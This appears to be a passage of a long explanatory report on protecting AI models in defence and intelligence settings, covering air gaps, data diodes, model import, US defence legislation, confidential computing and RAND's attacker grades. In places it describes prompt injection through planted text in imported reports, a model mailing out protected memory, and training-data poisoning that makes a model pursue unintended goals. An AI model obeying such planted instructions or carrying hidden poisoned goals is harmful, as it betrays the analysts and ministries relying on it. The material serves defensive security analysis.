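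An isolated system would be useless to an intelligence analyst if no data entered it from outside. Some of the forty reports on the river, for example, begin as newspaper articles. Ministries therefore use *cross-domain devices*, which pass data between networks of different sensitivity.

The simplest is the *data diode*, which sends light down a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no command, bug or stolen password can make data flow backwards. Because there is no return path for requesting lost data, the sender has to add redundant data in advance.

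A diode does not stop malicious files from coming in, so the ministry adds a *guard*, a device that inspects content. Britain's NCSC publishes a design for importing data safely. One machine, which the designers assume an attacker may take over, converts each complex file into a much simpler format. A one-way link carries the result to a second machine, which checks that it has the simple format and discards it if not. A malicious document might compromise the first machine but would have difficulty spreading beyond it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) similarly expects guards to apply redundant, independently built filters that no data can bypass.

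None of this stops the planted sentence in the river example from reaching the model. The guard can strip macros and hidden code from a press report and reduce it to plain text, but the sentence is already plain text, so it gets through even when the guard works correctly. The air gap is more useful afterwards, because a model that follows a hostile instruction cannot email secrets to the attacker, though it can still write a misleading summary.

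Any approved path into an accredited network can also carry malware. In 2008 a worm spread through US military networks on thumb drives. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, later wrote that an infected drive had carried it into classified systems, and the Pentagon blamed foreign spies. Shachtman (2010) reported in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that some of the troops who had fought the worm doubted that spies were responsible. They described it as a relatively harmless variant of a three-year-old program. If they were right, the worm got past the network boundary without a capable adversary behind it.

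Recent evidence supports separating classified networks from unclassified ones. In November 2026, intruders breached an unclassified network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to collect open-source intelligence. No classified information leaked, according to *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026). The Associated Press's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (2026) relied on one anonymous source, so the details may change, but separation kept the intruders away from secrets, as it should. That leaves open whether they could have altered material on its way to classified readers, which is a greater worry for anyone who feeds such material to a model.

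A network that relies on encryption to separate it from other traffic has an air gap only as long as the encryption holds. SIPRNet connects bases around the world, partly over lines that also carry other traffic, and encryption keeps the two apart. The NSA also lets agencies send classified data over commercial equipment if they wrap it in two independent layers of encryption. According to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which explained a government warning earlier that week. The disclosure does not show that classified links are affected.

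The measures fit the ladder of attackers like this:

| Measure | Attacker it mainly addresses | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Remote user with no account | Text, files and updates that the ministry imports |
| Diode and guard | Outsider who wants data out, or hides code in a file | A plain-text instruction; altered weights in a valid format |
| Separate hardware | Tenant of the same machine | Another approved tenant |
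| SCIF | Burglar or eavesdropper | A technician with permission to enter |
| TEMPEST | Listener outside the building | Anyone already inside |
| Clearances | Administrator with a suspicious background | One who changes sides later, or loses a password |
| Authorisation | Nobody in particular; it finds careless configuration | Flaws that the assessor misses or the official accepts |

### How a model gets in

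A commercial model arrives as a bundle containing the weights, the program that serves them, the drivers for the accelerator chips and usually a container. Procedures differ between agencies but are broadly similar. On an unclassified machine, staff check the supplier's signature, scan the software for known flaws and record a hash, or fingerprint, of the files. They then send the bundle through a data diode, or copy it to an approved drive that an authorised person carries across. On the classified side, staff compute the hash again and compare it with the original. They test the model on the machines it will use, and the responsible official decides whether to authorise it.

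A model's size slows its transfer through a data diode but does not prevent it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A diode that passes a gigabit per second can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours.

The file's contents are harder to check. A guard can convert a document into plain text because people know what a document is supposed to contain. It can also reject any weights file that holds more than numbers, which rules out files that run an attacker's code as they load. But no guard can determine from a trillion numbers what the model will do when a report mentions a particular brigade. A matching hash doesn't help either if the file was already unsafe before it entered the network.

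Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had spent 18 months putting GPT-4 on an isolated Top Secret cloud. The model there could read files but did not learn from them, which kept users' secrets out of its weights. It also meant the model would become outdated unless improvements were brought in by the same route as the original.

Security fixes also have to cross the boundary into an isolated network, so the boundary can weaken the security it is meant to provide. In Lawrence (2026), *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's network defence, admitted that the military had postponed maintenance of its systems for three decades. He said that *zero-days*, flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists, had increased tenfold. Defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, he said, but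 an attacker with AI can now chain several minor ones together. An isolated network may be behind on fixes for those minor flaws.

Updating quickly has its own dangers. When the NSA's classified network went down in November 2026, there was no immediate sign of an attack, and *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a possible link to a series of software upgrades. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia also doubted that rogue AI or a foreign actor was behind that month's spate of network outages (Walsh, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*).

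### What runs where in late 2026

The Pentagon's general-purpose AI service, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and approval for IL5. The service is for unclassified work, which can still be sensitive at that level. The department added an OpenAI product on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, and xAI's Grok arrived at about the same time.

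One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered him no programming interface, could not work inside his inbox and would not let him build agents. These restrictions partly help security, because an assistant that can't read incoming mail is immune to an attack like EchoLeak. But they may not last, since members of the platform's own task force were already teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July. Each new connection is another way for planted text to reach the model.

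The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies for intelligence and targeting work, is the best-known AI system on classified networks. By September, after a contract dispute, it had moved from Anthropic's models to others, including ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of classified AI work had made the change. He said depending on a single model had been a mistake and that he wanted several. Using several is a sensible precaution in case a supplier falls behind or has a dispute with its customer, but each additional model adds a bundle, a stream of updates and a company to trust.

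Allied organisations are buying similar products. In November 2025, Google announced that NATO's communications agency would use its air-gapped cloud, with AI services, for the alliance's training and analysis centre in Poland. The contract gives NATO control over where its data is stored, but NATO would still be running Google's software.

### What Congress ordered

The US Congress evidently did not think existing accreditation covered AI well enough. Its fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains two sections on the security of the Pentagon's AI.

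The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a single AI cybersecurity policy across the Department of Defense. The policy must address malicious model files, tampering, leaks, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and supply-chain attacks. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Secretary of Defense had 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put the policy into effect, and until 31 August to report to the armed services committees on existing practice and its gaps. Congress also required the report to cover unauthorised AI software, acknowledging that staff may bring in tools that no official has approved.

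The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) comes closer to addressing an adversary with infrastructure access. It requires a framework for both physical security and cybersecurity, covering insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and the theft of systems or data. The Secretary must then write the framework's requirements into procurement rules that bind companies that develop, store or host AI for the department. Model weights are expressly included in what the framework protects.

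An accredited network protects only the copy of the model inside it. The developer keeps the original on its own machines, where a thief can steal it without entering a military base. Under Section 1513, the strictest requirements on contractors must provide protection "similar" to that of national security systems, with priority for the most capable models. The act sets no test for "similar" and doesn't adopt, for instance, the SL5 Standard, which tries to specify what resisting the most capable states would require.

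Under the same section, however, the framework should build on existing documents where feasible, including the NIST series, which rests on many assumptions about the underlying system. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of any requirements he imposes on companies against how much they would slow AI development and deployment. According to War on the Rocks, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 similarly calls for adopting advanced AI faster in national security and also for securing it. A contractor who finds a control expensive can therefore cite the statute to argue that the control slows the country's AI development and deployment. How often that argument should succeed depends on how likely a theft is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

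In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, welcomed both sections. It pointed out that an insider or outsider could poison training data so that a model pursues goals its commanders never intended. An accredited facility would not prevent this if the poisoning happened before delivery.

The statute gives outsiders few ways to check progress. Section 1513 required only an update to the defence committees within 180 days and set no deadline for the framework itself. Neither section requires the department to publish what it sends to Congress. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the June and August dates. In April, before those dates, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) identified the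 department's implementation as a subject for congressional oversight. It also listed other provisions of the act that set time limits for officials who authorise cloud services, direct the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by states, and address publicly available models in classified settings.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets out a subcommittee's proposals from May 2026, which the final act may change or drop. They would require the Pentagon to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, set up a process for bringing new models onto its platforms quickly, and plan the modernisation of its Top Secret networks, including the computing for AI. The first requirement would at least produce a record of what goes wrong inside the boundary, which an authorisation can't supply because it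 assesses risk in advance.

### The Mythos test

On 11 June 2026, Senator Warner, then vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a claim that would refute this view if it were literally true. He said Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and named as his source General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

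Warner spoke at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on innovation, affordability and American dominance, according to the official notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The four witnesses came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and a research institute critical of the AI industry. None represented the NSA or Cyber Command. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release. His statement is therefore a senator's summary of something a general had told him, given in support of that argument.

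Twelve days later, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) gave a more cautious version. A US official said that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic on a test. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. A flaw may be in code that an attacker can't reach, or may be exploitable only in combination with other flaws. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stressed that the agencies were testing their own defences and that the account came from one unnamed official.

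Nobody has said publicly which or how many systems the agencies tested, what access the model had at the start, what other tools it used or how much its operators steered it. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the quote literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

In *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), specialists at the security advisory firm IANS gave further reasons for doubt. Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence that Mythos could find significant flaws without an expert to direct it. That was fair in June but looks much weaker now that two OpenAI models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated network unaided. Jake Williams argued that classified networks offer very little to attack, because an intruder has to get onto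 them first. His point, which is essentially the argument for the air gap, has held up better.

Even the cautious version is a problem for anyone who relies on accreditation. A classified system normally can't run without an authorisation, so the flaws that Mythos identified were probably in systems an official had approved. Either the assessors had missed the flaws or the official had accepted them, perhaps because exploiting them seemed to take too much work to be a concern. AI reduces that work, so the risk the official accepted can grow even if the system stays the same.

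The practical advice also partly conflicts. Aaron Turner, another of the IANS specialists, recommended extreme isolation for systems that their owners can't update as fast as AI may produce attacks. Stanton wants an end to delayed updates. A ministry can do both, but the more tightly it seals a network, the more work each update takes and the more it depends on the few people allowed to carry updates in. Those people are already past the barrier that Williams describes, as is the bribed administrator, who has a clearance, a badge and an account.

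## The view that hardware should shut out the operator

Clearances, escorts and logs make it less likely that an administrator will misuse his power to read a server's memory, but he still has it. *Confidential inference* is meant to remove that power. The model runs inside *trusted execution environments* (TEEs), regions of a processor designed so that even the operating system and the machine's operator cannot read or change what runs there. The administrator can still install, restart and unplug the machine, but any memory he dumps should be unreadable.

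Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to the arrangement. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret, the data owner wants to keep the prompts and answers secret, and the service provider wants to host both without being able to see either. If the hardware enforces the separation, none of them has to trust the other two. This could settle a dispute in which an AI company is reluctant to put its weights in a building it doesn't control and a ministry is reluctant to send secrets to the company's servers. With TEEs, the company could ship encrypted weights to the ministry's data centre.

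The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes the technology, argues that contracts and certifications cannot close this gap because customers cannot check them while the system is running. Products have begun to appear. *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* (Buck, April 2026) describes a preview of Google's Gemini models on customers' own premises, with NVIDIA hardware hiding prompts from whoever runs the machines. Google Cloud says that the air-gapped version of the same product line is authorised for US Secret and Top Secret missions, but this doesn't establish that any classified customer has turned on the confidential mode.

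### One request from start-up to reply

Suppose the ministry runs its river assistant this way, on a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The protection starts before anyone types a question.

As the machine boots, each piece of software is hashed before it runs, from the firmware up to the operating system. If *c*ₖ is the *k*th component, the hardware keeps a running value

*m*ₖ = H(*m*ₖ₋₁, *c*ₖ),

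which works like the chained audit log but sits in a register that software can add to and never overwrite. A tampered component goes into the register before it gets a chance to run, so it can't erase the evidence afterwards. Engineers call the final value a *measurement*.

The next step is *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is running. Schambach and colleagues describe the procedure for both chips. On the Intel side, a small signing program on the same machine signs the measurement with a key that Intel has certified. On the NVIDIA side, the verifier sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns it inside a signed report, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The GPU creates the signing key at boot and certifies it with an identity key embedded in the chip. The verifier then checks the chain of certificates, queries NVIDIA for any that have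 been revoked, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. Attesting both chips took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 trials. However, the verifier was on the same machine, and the researchers had to skip some checks because their processor was a pre-production model.

The weights are stored encrypted, and their key is held in a separate key service. The TEE sends that service its attestation and a fresh public key whose private half never leaves the TEE. If the measurements in the attestation match the approved list, the key service encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. The message travels over the operator's network, but the operator can't decrypt it. If anything in the software has changed, the key service doesn't send the key and the model doesn't load.

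The TEE on the processor now fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them. It encrypts them again to send them over the link to the GPU, which decrypts them into a protected part of its memory. Sources disagree about whether data in that memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that it is, while *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says that the chip only blocks access to it. Blocking access is enough against an administrator who has only software access, but perhaps not against someone with physical access to the chip and the right equipment.

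When the analyst asks about bridging units, her software checks the server's attestation and encrypts the question with a key that only the TEE can use. The load balancer and the host machine pass along text they can't read. Inside the TEE, the model server decrypts the question, splits it into tokens and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link. The answer comes back the same way, and the TEE encrypts it for the analyst before sending it out.

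A buyer should ask where the encryption of prompts ends, because a provider can decrypt them before passing them to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this a legitimate design, since it still protects the weights. It suits a model owner who worries about theft, but a ministry that bought it to keep its prompts secret would still be exposing them to the provider.

### Three ways to include the accelerator

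TEEs began in ordinary processors, but large models run mostly on accelerators, which are separate devices. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three ways of extending TEE protection to accelerators.

| Design | Where readable data exists | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| TEE in the accelerator alone | The accelerator | Any flaw in the accelerator's hardware, firmware or driver |
| One TEE in the processor and one in the accelerator | Both chips | The same, plus any flaw in the processor or in the software inside its TEE |
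| Ordinary accelerator attached to a processor's TEE | Both chips and the link between them | Data on the link; the accelerator's memory and debugging tools, unless something else locks them |

Putting the trusted execution environment (TEE) only in the accelerator leaves the smallest attack surface, because the rest of the server passes along only encrypted data. Every step that needs plaintext, including tokenization, must then run on the accelerator. Current NVIDIA systems use two TEEs, one in the processor and one in the accelerator. A ministry with such a system has to trust two chip makers and the entire guest operating system inside the processor's TEE.

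The third design is for accelerators with no protection of their own. The processor or hypervisor can reserve the accelerator for the TEE, for instance by letting only certain processor cores reach it. Alternatively, the owner can treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE, which puts the accelerator inside the boundary by definition but also brings in the operating system and all its services. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that attaching an ordinary accelerator is "not airtight", since data crosses the link unencrypted. This design is the weakest of the three for a ministry worried about a technician alone in the server room.

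The comparison treats the accelerator as one device, but the largest models need many. Yin and Wang tested a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs joined by switches. They ran confidential workloads for two customers at once, and each customer saw only its own GPUs. But the operator controls the software that sets up the switches, so a system meant to exclude the operator still depends on the operator's software. Customers can verify neither that software nor the routing tables it writes. Yin and Wang do not demonstrate an attack through this gap, and the traffic between the GPUs is encrypted.

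NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin platform joins 72 GPUs in one rack. NVIDIA says its confidential computing covers the full rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between the chips. A customer could not learn from this encryption alone who programmed the switches.

### Removing the operator's access instead

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that it built its Nitro System, the hardware and hypervisor beneath its rented servers, without any way for staff to log in to a host or read a customer's memory. Maintenance engineers get a limited set of logged commands, none of which can reach customer data. The drawback is that AWS staff can't examine a subtle fault on the machine where it happened and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware.

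According to AWS, the security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. A review of the architecture is weaker evidence than an inspection of the machines in service. AWS has since provided stronger evidence for one component. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes this component, a small program that controls all access to customers' memory. AWS has mathematical proofs that the program keeps one virtual machine's data hidden from the others and from the rest of the hypervisor. The proofs cover the core operations of starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, and assume that the hardware and the compiler are correct. The component is available on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, and AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

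The two approaches protect against different people. In the Nitro System, the company that runs the servers also designs the hardware, writes the hypervisor and vouches for both. This shuts out a bribed AWS technician, but the customer still has to trust AWS as an institution, including its ability to keep intruders out of its software updates. With a TEE from an independent chip maker, the customer gets a signature from someone other than the operator. A US agency may be content to trust AWS, but a ministry in another country might worry about what a US court could order the company to change.

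The Nitro approach is also easier to adopt. A ministry that runs its own servers could remove remote shells and restrict maintenance to a short list of commands without buying new chips. Outages would then last longer when something unusual breaks.

### A service built against its own staff

The best-documented service of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too large for an iPhone. Apple set five requirements for it: the servers use a person's data only to answer the request and then delete it, technology rather than policy enforces the promises, staff have no privileged access, an attacker can't single out one user, and outsiders can check all of this.

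Each server encrypts its data volume with random keys that it discards at every restart, so any data left on the disk becomes unreadable without anyone having to delete it. The servers have no general-purpose log. Only specified and audited measurements can leave the machine, so an engineer can't turn on detailed logging during an outage and then forget about it.

The rule against singling people out limits what attackers can do once they break into a server. Requests carry a one-time credential that proves the user is entitled to the service without revealing who they are, and a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. The phone encrypts each request for a small group of servers. An attacker who controlled one server would therefore see a small random share of the traffic and couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it. This works because Apple has enough users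 to hide each person among them. A ministry with thirty analysts and two servers has too few users for this, so an attacker who breaks into one of its servers already knows whose questions he is reading.

Apple both makes the chips and runs the service, so a chip's signature alone would give outsiders only Apple's own assurance. Apple therefore records every software release in a public, append-only log. Phones send data only to servers that attest to running a logged release, so the company could not secretly give one server special software. It promises to publish each release for inspection within 90 days, or sooner if an update replaces it. A bad release could run for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it, though they would know it existed. Apple (2026) has also published an Ernst & Young report on its controls over server setup, covering the year to April 2026. A defence ministry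 could hardly publish its software, but it could have a separate agency with cleared inspectors keep the log.

In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, using Intel and NVIDIA's confidential computing. Apple does not rely on that technology alone to stop attacks from outside the protected virtual machine. It also verifies the host's firmware and operating system, and it keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the fleet. For components that could leak user data, it wants attestation from at least two independent vendors, so that an attacker could not pass the check with one stolen signing key. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Apple has a lot of experience in this field, so a ministry that intends to rely entirely on one TEE should take into account Apple's decision not to.

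### What the ministry must still trust

Confidential inference shortens the list of people and components that can betray a secret, but the list doesn't become empty.

This approach still requires trust in the chip maker. Attestation depends on the maker keeping its signing keys secret, because someone who stole a suitable key could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine TEE. The key service would then send the thief the key to the weights. The verifier also depends on the maker for certificates, lists of revoked keys and reference measurements. An air-gapped network can't fetch these live, so staff have to import copies, and a chip that NVIDIA has revoked might still pass days later. The scheme also assumes that the TEE withstands physical tampering and *side channels* (clues such as timing and power use), and researchers dispute how far it does.

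The code inside the TEE is on the list because it handles the readable weights and prompts. Attestation proves which program is running but does not prove that the program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the program's source code, then check that the compiled program matches it. The cleanest way to check is a *reproducible build*, in which each party compiles the source separately and gets an identical file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about old versions. If the ministry retires a program because of a flaw but forgets to remove it from the approved list, an attacker can start it again, pass attestation, and use the flaw to take the weights.

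Even sound code may give administrators a way in, such as the Kubernetes command session. Schambach and colleagues blocked this access by having the key service release secrets to the measured application instead of the whole virtual machine, and by disabling memory dumps inside it. The change had no measurable effect on the model's speed.

That leaves the administration interface, above all the one for the key service. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but the provider, or an intruder with a stolen administrator account, could use it to decrypt the weights. The model owner can instead run a key service on its own machine, but must then build it well and protect its connection to the TEE. A third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves. RAND, a US research institute, in effect requires this for the two highest levels of its scale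 for protecting weights. This is hard, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage to keep a key through a restart. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights.

In a ministry's own data centre, the key service and the servers need different administrators. If the same person runs both, they can write and approve a program that prints out the prompts, and the hardware will correctly attest to it.

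When a company owns the model, hardware that hides the weights from whoever runs the server also hides them from the ministry using the model. The ministry then can't examine the model for tampering unless the company agrees, and it has to trust the company more as the protection gets stronger.

### What the attackers on the river could still do

The bribed administrator can no longer read the analyst's question, the forty reports in the server's memory or the answer.

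But the administrator may still be able to remove the three reports he wanted gone, because the document store often sits outside the TEE. If its files are unencrypted, he can delete them as before. If the ministry encrypts the store, he can still remove this morning's reports by restoring yesterday's copy, which he doesn't need to decrypt. Forough and colleagues note that TEEs do not prevent this sort of rollback without an additional mechanism. For example, whoever files the reports could sign a numbered list of them, which the TEE would check before the model answered. If the administrator also manages the analyst's workstation, he can read the question on her screen without attacking the TEE.

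The operator can always switch the service off. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects secrets by not running under the wrong conditions, and an operator who controls the power, the network and the scheduling of virtual machines can create those conditions at any time. The operator can also slow the machine down or block its access to the attestation service, so that the key needed to start the model never arrives. No chip design can prevent this, because the chip depends on someone else for electricity and a network. An outage is at least obvious to the analyst, unlike a doctored summary, and the practical defence against it is a second server under a different administrator.

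A TEE does not hinder the remote attacker, because it processes his planted instruction like any other input. If the assistant can send email, that instruction could make it send out the contents of its own protected memory. A TEE also does not hinder a supplier who poisoned the model in training.

### What it costs to run

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip maker, but it takes minutes per word. TEEs are far faster, although recent measurements of their throughput loss range from about 1% to more than 60%.

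*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100, which shrank as the GPU was given more work at once. It also found that running a model in a processor's TEE, without a GPU, can be cheaper or more secure. Its figures are the oldest, and the only ones from a university with no product to sell. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang for Phala, both of which sell confidential computing. Two of the four people behind ENCLAVEX have ties to Scontain, whose software it uses.

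| Measured by | GPU | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Small model, short prompts, 1 to 64 requests at a time | 63% falling to 35% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Large model with a capped rate of requests | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Models that use only part of their weights for each token, at full load | 25–28% |
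| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Small model, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Large model on four or eight GPUs, tuned software | 1.5–3% |

The results are compatible because the slowdown depends on how often the software sends data between the processor and the GPU. That data has to be encrypted every time, which takes longer. The GPU itself barely slows down. Yin and Wang timed a large matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed.

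Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slowed a model with 9 billion weights. Each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and the software sent about 185 instructions for every step of generating text, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and throughput fell by a third. In a synthetic test, bundling a whole step's instructions into one package cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

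Yin and Wang found a similar problem in vLLM's default settings. By default, vLLM overlaps copying one step's results with preparing the next, which saves time on an ordinary GPU. In confidential mode the copies have to queue, so the overlap wastes time. Turning it off recovered 57% of the loss for one model. Their B300 figures are mostly from single runs, made before they had to return the hardware, so the large effects are more reliable than the exact percentages.

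If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction *f*, the ministry needs 1/(1 − *f*) times as many GPUs for the same work. A 3% loss means 3% more hardware, and a 35% loss means 54% more. So the skill of the people who configure the servers affects the budget more than the choice of chip does. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable throughput gap between confidential and normal mode, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. A ministry would reach that limit at peak demand, at about nine in the morning, when staff all send requests at once.

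Restarts are slower as well. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion weights by the standard method, and 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loader. A delay of nearly five minutes is usually tolerable, but less so if the server crashes during a border incident.

### The British research programme

On 29 January 2026, the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced a joint research programme of its science department, AISI and the NCSC, and asked industry and academics for advice by 28 February. The programme aims to protect weights and other sensitive assets in the computing systems that train and run advanced models. The government was not offering contracts at that stage, but said it would use the replies to set research priorities and plan small technical trials.

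The Confidential Computing Consortium replied a day before the deadline, addressing five of the programme's eight research areas by number.

| Research area | What the government wants to explore | The Consortium's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-domain solutions | Controlled flows of data between AI systems at different levels of trust | None |
| 2. Trusted computing | Evidence that a system runs its approved hardware, software, weights and agents | Remote attestation as the cornerstone |
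| 3. Rights management for models | Preventing copying, and confirming that the approved weights are running | Release the key only to an approved, attested program |
| 4. Verifiable confidential computing | Better resistance to side channels and stronger assurance | A common format for attestation reports from different chip makers |
| 5. Advanced cryptography | Computing on data while exposing less of it | Encryption that future quantum computers can't break |
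| 6. Monitoring of interconnects | Spotting intruders on the fast links between accelerators and storage | None |
| 7. Observability | Visibility across the whole system, to detect and investigate attacks | None |
| 8. Defence against adversarial machine learning | Stopping attackers from learning about a model through its answers | TEEs block direct copying from memory; monitoring and limits on queries must do the rest |

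The Confidential Computing Consortium has an obvious stake in the question, but it concedes that hardware cannot fully prevent someone from extracting a model through its ordinary interface, and that isolation does not protect against poisoned data or false entries in an agent's memory. It offers little on side channels, which the government had specifically asked about, and a common report format would not reduce the information a chip leaks through them.

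Its failure to address observability matters more for defence. The features that stop a hostile administrator from seeing what is happening inside a server also stop the security team from seeing it. NVIDIA disables detailed timing and profiling of the GPU in confidential mode because those tools could leak the data being processed, and Apple's servers have no general log for an investigator to read. If an intruder gets inside a TEE through a flaw in its code, the defenders may have less evidence to work with than they would on an ordinary server. They could put monitoring software inside the TEE, but that adds more code that can read the secrets, and somebody has to decide who may see its output.

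## The view that AI systems must withstand the most capable states

Confidential inference takes away the operator's access, but a hostile state has other ways in. It could place a spy in the company that writes the code inside the TEE, swap a component on its way to the data centre, or exploit an unpublished flaw in the processor. People who hold this view therefore first ask how many people, how much money and how many years a state would commit to an attack, and then work out what a defender would need to stop it.

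The view rests mostly on two documents. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out a scale of attackers and matching levels of protection, and in March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published draft requirements for the top of that scale. Both address AI companies, so a ministry has to adjust some of their assumptions.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and read accounts of past attacks. They listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to steal a model's weights. Some are ordinary, such as cracking a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, wiretaps, an armed break-in and a military takeover. The researchers included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched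 for cases that are not public.

They then sorted attackers into five grades of "operational capacity" (OC). Each has a matching Security Level (SL), the protection needed to stop it.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to | Head start | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
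| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5 |

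According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations get OC5 resources. The neighbouring army in the river example may be unable to mount an OC5 operation at all. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. An insider recruited by a leading state is more dangerous than that grade suggests, because he combines his own access with the state's resources.

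For each method and grade of attacker, the experts estimated the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. They scored this chance from 1 (at most 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. Getting a spy hired scored 1 for the three lowest grades, 3 (40–60%) for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Bribery already scored 4 for OC3. RAND first assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, then adjusted the levels in further discussions.

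A score of 1 can still mean a serious risk. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which for *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 5 is 67%. Repeated attempts on the same target are rarely independent, because a failure may alert the defender. But a state can also try several companies.

All these scores are judgements, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. They agreed least about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most attacks of that kind never become public, so public evidence can't settle the disagreement. The grades give companies and governments a common vocabulary, but the line between SL4 and SL5 is very uncertain.

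### What the top levels add

At SL3, a company sharply limits who can reach the weights and requires those people to use software that resists copying. At SL4, it builds its most critical protections into hardware, including confidential computing, rather than relying on software alone. SL5 adds a completely isolated network for the weights, supervision of everyone who touches the system, and encryption keys that nobody can recover if the company loses them.

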